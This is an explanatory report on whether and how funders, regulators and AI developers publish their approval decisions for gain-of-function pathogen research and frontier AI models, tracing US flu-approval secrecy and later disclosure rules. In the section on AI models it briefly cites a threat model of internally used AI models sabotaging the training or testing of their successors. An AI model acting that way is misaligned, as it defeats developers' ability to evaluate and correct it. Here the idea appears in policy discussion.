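# Public disclosure of approval decisions for dangerous research and frontier AI models

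## What is an approval decision, and which parts of it could be published?

An approval decision is the answer (yes, no, or yes with conditions) that a funder, regulator or company gives to a plan for work that could cause serious harm. It comes at the end of a prospective review, in which experts assess a planned experiment, training run or model release before it goes ahead. Public funders call for these reviews when an experiment could make a virus or bacterium more dangerous. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run them on their most capable models, which might help a user build a weapon or might act against their developers' wishes.

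Reviewers in both fields write down more than they publish. The decision record is everything written about a decision, from the fact that a review took place to the objections of a reviewer who was overruled. An agency or company can publish some parts of this record and withhold others, so whether they should publish more has no single answer.

### A flu experiment

Suppose a virologist asks a public agency to pay for an experiment that may make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. This is gain-of-function research, which means changing an organism's genes so that it gains a new or stronger trait. *High Risk Research* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, identifies the small, disputed part of this field as experiments that could make a microbe more likely to sicken or kill humans. Supporters value this work because it can show which mutations to watch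 for in nature. GAO found broad agreement that it has taught scientists how pathogens spread and cause disease, but no agreement on how much it has led directly to vaccines or drugs.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set out the steps of a review in its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually known as the P3CO framework. The funding agency first had scientists judge whether the proposal was good science. It then asked whether the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP), a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a department-level panel with expertise in biosafety, law, ethics, public health and other subjects. The panel judged the proposal against eight criteria. These required, for instance,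 that the benefits to society justify the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the laboratory show it could respond quickly to an accident. The panel recommended against funding any project that did not meet all eight. Otherwise it could recommend funding the project as proposed, on condition that the scientists modified certain experiments, or on condition that they added safeguards. The agency then made the final decision.

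*Research Reviews*, a web page of ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinates these reviews, lists four projects that went through the panel. Two were flu projects of roughly the kind described above. The panel cleared them with changes in 2018, and the funder began paying for them in 2019. These approvals later drew a backlash over secrecy.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the framework in July 2026. It bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, meaning work that could make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could significantly harm society. Proposals that might qualify go to a new Independent Third-Party Review Body (ITPRB). The old panel judged whether an experiment was worth its risks. The new body still receives a risk-benefit assessment, but its main job is to make sure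 that proposals stay outside the DGOF category. As before, the reviewers recommend and the funding agency decides.

### An AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. Some legal definitions instead use the amount of computation that went into training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet such laws, relies on computation thresholds, while its older in-house framework does not.

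A developer has to consider a model's dangers when it decides whether to train the model or continue training it, whether to let its own staff and systems use it, and whether to release it to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate precautions. The decision about internal use is easy to overlook because there is no public launch, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) places the near-term danger of sabotage mostly there, in models that AI companies use heavily themselves and that could tamper with the training or testing of their successors.

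At Anthropic, for example, specialists assess the risks and draft a risk report, arguing how large the risks from the company's models are and why the company accepts them. Colleagues check the method and evidence for gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They pass their decision to the board and to an oversight trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

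OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the result. These rules are changing. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was keeping its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold. The company announced the hold itself, in effect publishing a "not yet" decision. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. The Chinese technology site IT之家 added in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that, under these guidelines, several senior managers would review the documents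 and each would hold a veto.

### Who decides

Public funders make most of the formal decisions about pathogen research, and AI developers mostly make the decisions about their own models. If both published their reasons, a funder would be accounting for public money spent on someone else's experiment, while a developer would be publishing its judgement of a product it wants to sell.

Both halves of that contrast have exceptions. The US pathogen rules work through federal funding, and the government only "strongly" encourages institutions without it to set up equivalent oversight. According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping all DGOF research would take further legislation. For AI, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks have become a foundation for law, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic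 thinks the best arrangement would probably have third parties judge whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

### What the file contains

The decision record divides into nine parts, which look like this for the two examples.

| Part of the record | The flu experiment | The AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the review | That a panel considered the project, and when | That the company assessed the model before training, internal use or release |
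| Criteria | The tests that every project must meet | The abilities that count as dangerous and the safeguards each one calls for |
| Outcome | Yes, no, or yes with changes | Go ahead, hold, or test further |
| Conditions | Altered experiments, stricter containment | Limits on access, monitoring, tighter security |
| Rationale | Why the benefits justify the risks and no safer method would do | Why the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable |
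| Evidence | The laboratory's risk-benefit analysis and mitigation plan | Results of tests on the model and its safeguards |
| Reviewers' names | The panel's members and their interests | The executives who signed, and any outside reviewers |
| Dissents | Members who wanted a no or tougher conditions | Objections from staff or outside reviewers |
| Decisions not to review | The funder's judgement that the rules do not apply | The company's judgement that a model adds no significant new risk |

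Reviewers can publish almost any of these parts without the others. HHS published its criteria in 2017, before the panel had judged any project under them. According to GAO, the programme that controls US work with especially dangerous germs and toxins reports only how many restricted experiments it reviewed and how many it approved or denied.

A rationale is easily confused with a finding that a project met a criterion. For the two flu projects, ASPR reports the panel's finding that no feasible, equally effective and less risky method existed. This states only that the projects met one of the eight criteria. A rationale would name the alternatives the panel considered and explain why each fell short, so that a virologist could disagree with it. The published conditions are also vague. ASPR discloses that the panel wanted changes to raise the benefits and lower the risks, but not what the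 changes were.

A funding agency's decision can also differ from the recommendation it received, so a reader who sees only one of them may draw the wrong conclusion. The ITPRB must report its recommendations to the public each year, but the agencies, which make the decisions, must send their annual reports on the reviewed research to White House officials. A reader of the public report could therefore learn that the ITPRB advised against a project without learning whether the agency funded it. The U.S. government also requires the ITPRB to provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but does not specify who receives this information.

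Decisions not to review are the hardest part to see, because no panel meets and no file is opened where anyone would look for one. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the US institute that most directly funds this research, a staff committee decided which proposals needed review by the department-level panel. GAO found that researchers could respond by removing the risky part of the work or submitting a new proposal, in which case the panel never saw it. Under the July 2026 policy, the first screen is a written statement by the scientists. The ITPRB may audit up to 25% of the statements that declare a project out of scope.

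AI models go through a similar screen. Anthropic covers every publicly deployed model in its risk reports, but it includes a model in internal use only if it determines that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already reported. A model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. For other models in internal use, the company decides, and its policy does not require it to publish a list of those it leaves out.

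### The decision and the results

Publishing a decision about research is different from publishing the research. In 2001 scientists made a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines, and GAO recounts that others feared someone might apply the same techniques to smallpox. A notice that a funder had approved the project, with the technical detail left out, would have revealed much less about those techniques.

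The rules have long treated publishing a decision separately from publishing research results, and have paid more attention to the results. One of the eight criteria in the HHS framework was that the scientists would communicate their results responsibly, so the panel judged how a laboratory would publish its findings. The framework did not require the panel to publish its own. In AI, a company can explain why it released a model without disclosing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the recipe for training it. The two are harder to separate when the record includes evidence, because a full account of why an experiment is safe, or of a test for a dangerous ability, may describe the experiment or the ability itself.

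### Why anyone would publish, or refuse to

Five considerations affect whether to publish each part of the record. Accountability favours publication, since outsiders cannot hold a reviewer to reasons they have never read. Trust may favour it too, because GAO expects openness about risk reviews to reassure the public that someone is managing the risks.

Information hazards are a reason against publication. These are risks that arise from spreading true information, for example because it helps someone cause harm. The U.S. government lists information hazards among the harms its July 2026 policy is meant to prevent, but does not define the term.

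Commercial confidentiality is another reason not to publish. Confidential business information covers trade secrets and other commercial facts that a reviewer must or may withhold, such as a vaccine maker's process or an AI model's architecture, cost or size. Publication can also create a security risk, because a record of how a laboratory protects its viruses or a company protects its models may help someone steal them.

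### When, to whom, and who makes the cuts

The timing of publication determines what readers can do with a record. An agency could publish before the work starts and hold the laboratory back until outsiders have had time to object. It could publish on the day it decides, whether or not the work begins at once. Or it could publish months later, when the virus exists and readers can only judge how well the reviewers did. The ITPRB's schedule is closest to the third option, because it reports yearly and a project could win approval soon after one report and run for most of a year before the next. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis with the release. For a model in internal use that poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it allows itself 30 days from recognising this, so the public may hear of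 the decision after the model has been in use for weeks.

Who sees a record is a separate choice, and somebody has usually seen even a "secret" one. Lawmakers might receive a fuller version than the public, and experts with security clearance a fuller one still. GAO found that in December 2024, HHS agencies sent a White House adviser the outcomes of their reviews of dual-use research (work that others could misapply to cause harm) and the safeguards for each project, but did not share this information with the public. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the complete risk report, the rest of the regular staff see a lightly edited one, and the public gets a version with more removed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another audience, four outside organisations that examine its systems from inside the company under agreed rules on what they may publish and when.

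Someone also has to decide what to redact before publication. In the US pathogen system, the ITPRB will redact its own annual report, removing anything that might compromise national security, the safety of the research, personal privacy or commercial secrets. GAO likewise considers HHS and its agencies best placed to choose what to share. Anthropic also makes its own redactions, but it marks each one, tries to give a brief reason, and asks any outside reviewer who sees the fuller text to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An outside review is compulsory when a report covers models that can automate AI research and omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the company's conclusions. Anthropic's executives, board or trust decide whether a report omits that much. In other cases, the trust can still call for an outside review of all or part of a report,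 but the company may keep that review private.

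## What happened when US pathogen approvals were kept secret?

In 2018 the HHS panel cleared two bird flu projects that had lost their federal funding four years earlier because of the risks. Neither the department nor its medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the approvals. The public heard about them in early 2019, when the journal *Science* reported that the studies could resume.

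The experiments were already controversial. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread more easily between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. After a public dispute over whether to publish the results, flu scientists voluntarily stopped this work for more than a year. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. According to ASPR, the two projects had already passed scientific peer review in 2013, so their funder moved the money to other research within the same awards when the pause began. The P3CO framework ended the pause in December 2017, and the funder sent both projects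 to the new panel.

### What the government withheld

HHS would not release the panel's reviews, saying they contained proprietary and grant-competition information. Scientists compete for grants by proposing new experiments, and a rival who read a review could copy their ideas.

The department was also secretive about the changes the panel had asked for, which the funder wrote into the terms of the awards. The Intercept's *Lab That Created Risky Avian Flu Had “Unacceptable” Biosafety Protocols* (2022) reported that Kawaoka's grant depended on additional safety measures, but the agency did not announce what they were.

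The panel's members were also anonymous, so outsiders could not check whether they had the kinds of expertise the framework required. GAO asked for the names several times and did not get them. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, a persistent critic of NIH, reported in *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say* that the panel's chair, Chris Hassell, had justified the secrecy by citing threats against NIH staff. He did not show GAO the threats. He at first refused to give the names even to the congressional committee that oversees the department, but later shared some with it in confidence.

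### The first exchange

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, criticised the approvals in the Washington Post on 27 February 2019. They wrote that approving dangerous research in secret "betrays the government's responsibility to inform and involve the public", according to excerpts that the health policy organisation KFF published in *U.S. Government Must Be Transparent, Involve Public Discussion*. They wanted the debate to extend beyond the United States because an escaped virus could spread to other countries. They also thought the credibility of science was at stake, because science depends on public support.

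NIH (2019) replied six days later in a statement by its director, Francis Collins. He said the reviews stayed closed "to preserve confidentiality and to allow for candid critique" of individual proposals. Once NIH funded a project, anyone could look it up in the agency's public grants database, and HHS intended to link to the funded projects from its own website. Collins also pointed out that the government had deliberated openly on this research for three years and taken public comments at every step.

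The government's openness about writing the rules did not answer Lipsitch and Inglesby's complaint, which was about how it applied them. The grants database helped more because it showed what NIH had funded. But it would not explain why the panel thought a project's risk was acceptable, and it would never list rejected projects as awards. A follow-up *Science* article, reposted by the University of Wisconsin–Madison as *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*, reported that HHS and NIH soon publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews.

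### What the critics wanted published

Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) turned their protest into specific demands in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*. The table compares the disclosures they asked for with what was public at the time.

| Disclosure requested | What the public had in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| Who takes part in the review | A list of required disciplines, with no names |
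| The government's assessment of benefits and risks for the two approved flu projects, released at once | The outcome, and the award details in the grants database |
| For future projects, the risk assessment and any dissenting views, before any money goes out | A plan to list projects after funding |
| What "responsible communication" of results would require | The phrase in the framework, with no definition |
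| The reviews behind privately funded work, from its funders and from authors who submit it to journals | A federal framework that covered only the department's own funding |

They also complained that outsiders couldn't tell how senior an official had to be to approve these experiments, and proposed that the NIH director or the health secretary sign each approval. They wanted most of the reviewers to come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies. They also wanted to require consent from state public health authorities, as Boston's authorities had to consent to a laboratory that handles the most dangerous germs.

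Inglesby and Lipsitch argued that these grants should be treated differently from ordinary ones, whose reviews are private. When NIH picks one cancer study over another, the main risk is losing the benefit of the study it turned down. That is a matter for the agency and the applicants, so confidentiality does the public little harm. An experiment that could start a pandemic endangers people who had no part in the application, so Inglesby and Lipsitch concluded that public safety should outweigh a researcher's interest in keeping plans private. They accepted that an agency could leave out details that would hurt the researchers' competitive position, provided that readers could still follow the decision.

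This is a good argument for publishing the rationale but a weaker one for publishing names, because readers can assess a risk calculation without knowing who did it. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the names for a separate reason, to check that the panel had the required expertise and no conflicts of interest. An agency could meet part of that need by publishing each member's field and type of employer.

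The government had already committed itself to openness in principle. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), which the White House science office (OSTP) issued eleven months before the HHS framework, asked agencies to make their review mechanisms transparent "to the maximum extent possible". Inglesby and Lipsitch held that HHS was breaching this guidance. But the wording gave the department some room. It asked for transparency about "funded projects", which HHS could claim to provide by listing them, and it did not cover projects that the panel turned down or never saw. It was also a recommendation, and each agency could interpret "possible" for itself.

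### The January 2020 meeting

By January 2020 the panel was reviewing a third proposal. When NPR asked for general details, it learned only that reviews before funding were not public, according to KETR's *How Much Should The Public Be Told About Research Into Risky Viruses?* (2020). In the fullest official defence of the policy, Carrie Wolinetz, NIH's associate director for science policy, told NPR that federal rules protect discussions before an award, which keeps rivals from stealing ideas and lets reviewers speak frankly. She added that if the panel found a study too alarming to fund, advertising the idea might be unwise.

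The two scientists at the centre of the dispute were more open to disclosure than the agency that funded them. Kawaoka told NPR that NIH should openly announce the funding and disclose the review process, as long as this did not compromise security or his staff's safety. Fouchier did not object to the public seeing a "coarse outline" of his plans. Rebecca Moritz, a biosafety official at Kawaoka's university, gave a more specific reason for caution. The government requires applicants to describe in detail how others could misuse the research, so the review file includes a discussion of misuse that an ordinary grant file would not.

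On 23 and 24 January 2020, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, met in Bethesda, Maryland, to discuss how much to disclose. Officials had already split its task into two phases. According to the slides in Wolinetz (2020), *Charge to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, the first phase would cover how to balance security and public transparency and produce its own report by about early summer. A longer review of the policies themselves would follow. NIH (2020) lists talks on peer review at NIH and the National Science Foundation, an army laboratory's dealings with its neighbours, and openness at Boston's high-containment laboratory.

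Inglesby (2020), in *Perspectives on Transparency and Security Regarding Enhanced PPP Research*, went further than the commentary and asked the board to give the public a chance to comment before the government released any money. In *Balancing Transparency and Security*, Resnik (2020), an NIH bioethicist speaking for himself, accepted that confidentiality protects reviewers from retaliation and makes them more candid, but he put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict disclosure because openness matters so much to science and society. He also listed options between full disclosure and none, including releasing reviewers' comments without their names and sharing information with selected audiences. Either would have given outsiders more information than HHS had, and the first would have preserved much of the candour that Collins and Wolinetz wanted to protect.

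The board did not deliver its transparency report on time. The meeting took place as a new coronavirus was spreading in China, and the pandemic put the work on hold, according to a later NPR story (Marfa Public Radio, 2023). The minutes of the board's February 2022 meeting still referred back to the charge from January 2020 (NSABB, 2022). When the board released draft recommendations that autumn, Lipsitch called the part on transparency "too weak and too nonspecific".

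### The projects the panel never saw

The panel could review only the projects that the funder sent to it. Inglesby and Lipsitch had focused on making the panel's work public, but publishing everything the panel wrote would have revealed nothing about projects it never received. The best-documented example is a grant for bat coronavirus research in Wuhan, because investigators spent years obtaining the file after the pandemic began.

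The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded the flu projects, awarded the grant in 2014 to EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), part of the department's case for barring EcoHealth from federal funding, reconstructs what happened. In May 2016 NIAID staff read EcoHealth's progress report and asked whether its experiments fell under the funding pause. EcoHealth planned to make chimeras, hybrid viruses assembled from parts of different coronaviruses. It replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be able to cause disease, and offered to stop and inform NIAID if any grew much better than set benchmarks or grew more efficiently in human airway cells.

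NIAID accepted this in July 2016 and decided that the pause did not apply. It told EcoHealth that if any hybrid grew more than ten times better than the virus it was built on, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with the hybrids and report to the agency. NIAID wrote this condition into the grant that November.

The condition grew weaker over the following years. NIAID left it out of the 2017 award by mistake. In the June 2018 award, NIAID told EcoHealth to notify it at once if a virus crossed the threshold and added that further research with that virus "may require review" under the P3CO framework, but no longer ordered EcoHealth to stop. When NIAID renewed the grant in 2019 for work on more distantly related animal viruses, it decided that the framework did not apply and dropped the condition.

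Almost none of this was public at the time. In late 2021, The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* drew on notes by congressional staff, whom NIH had allowed to read printed copies of the correspondence but not to keep them. According to these notes, the threshold came from Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president. NIH's principal deputy director had described it to Congress as "an additional layer of oversight", implying that the agency had devised it. The notes also record a July 2018 decision that the experiments, which the researchers had already carried out in mice, did not need review under the framework. U.S. Right to Know later obtained emails showing that an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists had vetted the proposal in 2016. Its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails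 show* reported that members had debated their concerns in private.

In one of the mouse experiments, a hybrid virus reached a viral load 10,000 times that of its parent. Whether this broke the condition is still in dispute. Daszak said that EcoHealth had reported the result in April 2018 and that nobody at the agency had responded. He also argued that the team had counted copies of the viral genome, not measured viral growth, and that the difference in viral load had disappeared by about the end of the first week. Virologists who spoke to The Intercept rejected this defence. NIH focused on a later report, which arrived nearly two years late, and asked for the original laboratory notebooks to settle what the experiments had found, but never received them. Several scientists told The Intercept that none of these viruses was close enough to SARS-CoV-2 to have started the pandemic, so the episode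 is evidence about US oversight but provides little evidence about the origin of COVID-19.

It also does not prove that NIAID made the wrong call. NIH has always maintained that the work did not need special review, and the panel might have agreed. But Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, noted that EcoHealth had justified the research by arguing that viruses like these posed a pandemic risk, and asked how it could then claim that they were exempt from rules on potential pandemic pathogens. Bloom could make this objection only after the notes came out, more than three years after the experiments. If NIAID had published a short statement in 2016 explaining why the pause did not apply, virologists could have challenged it before the work began.

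Other projects may have bypassed the panel. By late 2022 it had received three, while a Washington Post analysis of NIH's grants found eight that appeared to warrant review. Vague rules may have been as much the cause as reluctance to refer projects. The framework covered research "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen, and experts who advised GAO found no clear standard for what that meant. The Post also alleged that Collins and Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, had undercut the panel's authority. Infection Control Today's *Gain of Disfunction* reported that both men denied weakening oversight. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without a record of the projects that NIAID had considered and decided not to refer.

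### Two different complaints

Much of the anger about the approvals was about the research itself. Lipsitch had criticised earlier experiments of this kind, and *Debating the transparency surrounding risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, cites a *Nature* article of 27 January 2020 in which he argued for more openness and against government funding for certain studies. Publishing a careful rationale would have met the first demand but not the second, and might even have intensified the conflict by giving opponents specific claims to attack.

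Objections to the secrecy can still be separated from objections to the research, and Kawaoka's position is the clearest evidence. He was one of the scientists doing the work and wanted it to go ahead, but he largely agreed with the demand for openness and thought that NIH should announce the funding and disclose the review process. An agency could not easily have dismissed that demand as a tactic of people who wanted to stop the work. Some of the reaction to the Wuhan grant, however, came from people who believed that the research had caused the pandemic. They would have been angry about the grant even if it had been publicized, so their anger does not show what effect the secrecy had.

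### What the secrecy protected and what it cost

Some of what HHS withheld deserved protection, such as discussion of how to misuse an altered flu virus and the security arrangements of the laboratory holding it. Threats against staff are also a reason to be careful with names, but Hassell's account of them came years after the flu approvals and does not explain why the panel was anonymous in 2018.

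The other justifications look weaker. Competition for ideas matters most before a grant is awarded, and these two projects had been through peer review in 2013 and were about to appear in a public database. The government was not trying to keep the science secret either. Wolinetz told NPR that NIH would expect researchers funded after this review to publish their findings as usual. The public would eventually be able to read how the scientists had altered the viruses, but not why the government had approved the work.

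Secrecy also kept relevant facts out of the debate. In November 2013 Kawaoka's laboratory had two accidents with modified H5N1 strains in a single week, a spill and a needle prick. The risk of infection was low, but NIH discovered that the university planned to quarantine researchers at home even after high-risk exposures, and it threatened to suspend or end the grant until the university changed the plan. One accident became public after 18 months and the other in 2021, so only one was public in 2019, when people were arguing about whether to trust this laboratory. The university said that the strains were not known to spread between mammals and that its flu laboratory had never put the public at risk. The panel may well have considered the accidents and found the new precautions adequate, and a published rationale would have shown whether it did.

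Somewhat more information became public afterwards. In December 2019 a trainee's breathing hose came loose for a few seconds while colleagues worked on an H5N1 transmission experiment in ferrets, possibly part of the approved project. The university now describes the incident on its website, in *Dec. 9, 2019*. In *UW–Madison responds to USA Today opinion piece about lab safety*, it accuses the journalist Alison Young of distorting what happened then and in 2013. Readers can compare the two accounts, but they could not examine the panel's reasons for approving the flu work.

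HHS even kept secret a decision that would have helped it answer critics, who suspected the panel of approving whatever the funder wanted. The proposal that NPR asked about in January 2020 was almost certainly the flu project that the funder had referred in 2019. The official list of reviewed projects now shows that the panel judged its pandemic-risk component unacceptable, and the funder paid only for the rest. The department's policy was to publish details only of projects it had funded.

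## What do US pathogen reviewers publish now?

HHS publishes its account of the panel's reviews on one web page, where ASPR lists the four projects that NIH sent to the panel between 2018 and 2024. The panel cleared none of them exactly as proposed.

| Sent to the panel | Title on the list | Panel's finding | What the funder did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mimicking evolution to define mechanisms of airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019; funding has since ended |
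| 2018 | Transmissibility of Avian Influenza Viruses in Mammals | Acceptable with changes | Released the money in 2019; funding ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | Centers of Excellence for Influenza Research and Surveillance | ePPP part unacceptable as proposed | Funded the rest until March 2021 |
| 2024 | None given | ePPP part unacceptable as proposed | Funded nothing |

For the three funded projects, ASPR links to NIH's grants database, which lists each award and the resulting papers and patents. For the 2024 proposal, ASPR gives only the year and the outcome. It does not name the virus, the university or the criterion the proposal failed, because HHS does not publish information about proposals it did not fund.

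That rule protects an applicant's unpublished ideas, but it also hides the decisions that would best help other scientists learn where the limit lies. The 2019 entry is not much more helpful, because its title belongs to a whole network of flu research centres and a reader cannot tell which experiment the panel rejected. The list also omits the dates of the panel's decisions, its members' votes, the changes it required, and the proposals that NIAID's staff considered but never sent on.

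### Requests for more

Pressure to publish more has come partly from the government's own advisers and auditors. When HHS reconvened the NSABB in February 2022, it went beyond the transparency question left unfinished in 2020 and asked the board to review the policies on both ePPP research and dual-use research of concern, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In its draft report, the board found wide gaps in oversight and noted that privately funded research with pandemic risks took place largely out of sight, U.S. Right to Know reported. In its final report, released on 6 March 2023, the board called for a more transparent review process, though it can only advise.

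GAO was more concrete in 2023, when it recommended that HHS tell the public what expertise its reviewers have and how they apply the criteria, which comes close to asking for a rationale. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and by December 2025 it had not acted. That is unusual, since HHS and other departments carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO made over a decade on the safety and security of pathogen research.

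For its January 2026 report, GAO looked beyond the panel to all the pathogen research that four HHS agencies fund or conduct. It compared what the agencies publish with the federal standard that managers should give outsiders good information. It also applied its own transparency principle, that an overseer should share key information with the people its work affects most, here researchers and the public. GAO found that the agencies only partly met this principle. They knew the outcomes of their risk reviews, the precautions they had required and the number of projects they supported. They reported this to other officials, including the White House, but did not regularly publish it.

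NIH officials told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the germs and toxins named in the dual-use policies. HHS's public list of reviewed projects covers four. Most of the work NIH counted may not have been alarming, because it was counted by the germ or toxin involved, and only certain experiments with these raise serious concerns about misuse.

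The agencies gave thin explanations for not publishing the information. FDA officials said nobody required them to, while ASPR and NIH pointed to general descriptions of their procedures online. ASPR and CDC officials told GAO they would support publishing totals, such as how many proposals the agencies reviewed and how many they turned down because of risk. Totals would help, but they are hard to interpret without the reasons for the decisions. For example, FDA officials said their agency had never refused a pathogen project over its risks, which could mean that applicants were careful or that reviewers were lenient.

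GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish outcomes, precautions and project totals, but this time it did not ask for the reasoning behind individual decisions. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that all dangerous gain-of-function research was on hold, and that once a new policy was in place it would "ensure public transparency about the scope of the research" and the steps taken to reduce risks.

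### Local committees and their minutes

Outsiders have gained the most from a change at the level of individual institutions. Any institution that receives NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material (DNA or RNA that has been joined together or made chemically) must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee has at least five members, including two from outside the institution, and decides what containment each project needs.

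For years anyone could ask for a committee's minutes, but outsiders had to know to ask, and the institution had to answer properly. In 2005 Hammond, a campaigner at the Sunshine Project, assessed how 218 college and university committees responded to his request for minutes. He concluded that they were badly prepared to review research that terrorists or armies could misuse. The committees and NIH officials countered that many universities had misunderstood broadly written guidelines, according to a news report that GMWatch reposted as *2463 breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005).

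On 28 March 2025 NIH announced that institutions must post the approved minutes of every biosafety committee meeting held from 1 June. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) tells committees to record the main points of discussion and the reasons for their decisions, though they need not attribute remarks to individuals. The minutes should describe the research, its risks, the safeguards and the containment level. The optional template also has space for conditions and for the number of votes for and against. Institutions may redact trade secrets and details that would "directly compromise" security. They may not redact the names of committee members or lead scientists, or the germs involved if that information is widely available elsewhere.

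HHS withheld these parts of the record for its own panel. The contrast is greatest for names, because NIH expects volunteers on university committees to accept publicity that federal reviewers of far more dangerous proposals did not. A national panel may attract more threats than a local one that handles mostly routine work, but that would justify protecting particular people, not keeping the whole membership secret.

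Institutions vary in what they have posted under the rule. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page has an entry for every month from June 2025 to at least March 2026. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2026) for 13 January name the seven members who attended and the six who did not, and give the risk group and containment level for a study of SARS-CoV-2 infection. NIH's (2025) minutes of its own committee's September 2025 meeting name individual reviewers of a cancer vaccine trial and summarise the presentation they heard. The committee approved a batch of other registrations together after nobody raised a question. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette reports that it has had no approved minutes to post since the rule began, perhaps because its committee has had nothing to review.

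NIH told institutions to post their biosafety committees' minutes "immediately" after the minutes are approved, but did not define the word. Regina Allen, who directs Virginia Tech's biosafety committee programme, said in CITI Program's podcast *The NIH Mandate for Posting IBC Minutes* that she settled on 24 hours, partly because another department controls the university's website. Committees usually approve their minutes at the next meeting, so the public learns of a monthly committee's decision about a month after the vote.

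The institution also makes its own redactions. Under Colorado State University's *SOP on redacting IBC meeting minutes or protocols prior to release* (2018), staff had to remove all locations, the names of researchers other than the lead scientist, and anything that might be patentable. The SOP dates from when the public could get minutes only on request. For some documents, the lead scientist made the first redactions and the university's lawyers made the final decision. NIH's 2025 guidance advises institutions to write down their redaction criteria but does not provide for outside review of individual redactions. GAO's January 2026 report describes the posting rule but does not test how well institutions follow it.

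Minutes have two larger limits as a substitute for federal disclosure. A biosafety committee decides how to do an experiment safely, not whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The rule also covers only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so it could miss an experiment that made a virus more transmissible by passing it repeatedly from animal to animal, without genetic engineering.

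In August 2026, NIH proposed to close the second gap. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy covering all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease. The policy would also apply to privately funded work if the institution receives any NIH money. It would make a version of the minutes template compulsory and require institutions to post minutes on their own websites, even when they use an outside company's committee (NIH, 2026). Institutions would also have to post reports of laboratory incidents, which outsiders can now obtain from NIH through freedom-of-information requests, according to NIH's comparison of the current and proposed rules (2026). Minutes and incident reports would stay public for at least five years, according to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026).

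In return, NIH would let a single committee member approve some lower-risk work, but the minutes would still have to list those approvals. Comments closed on 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text, so it cannot apply before mid-2027.

### The July 2026 policy

The July 2026 policy, which its drafters describe as a "robust, transparent, and accountable framework", creates many records, but most of them stay inside the government.

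| Record | Who receives it | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' written statements on whether proposals are in scope | The funding agency, which forwards those on potential DGOF proposals to the ITPRB and the White House budget office | None |
| Full risk-benefit assessment and mitigation plan | The funding agency, then the ITPRB | None |
| The ITPRB's charter, procedures and criteria | Not stated | None |
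| Names of the ITPRB's members | Not stated | Not stated |
| The ITPRB's recommendation | The funding agency, within 90 days where practicable | A yearly public report, with exceptions |
| The agency's funding decision and its rationale | Not stated | None |
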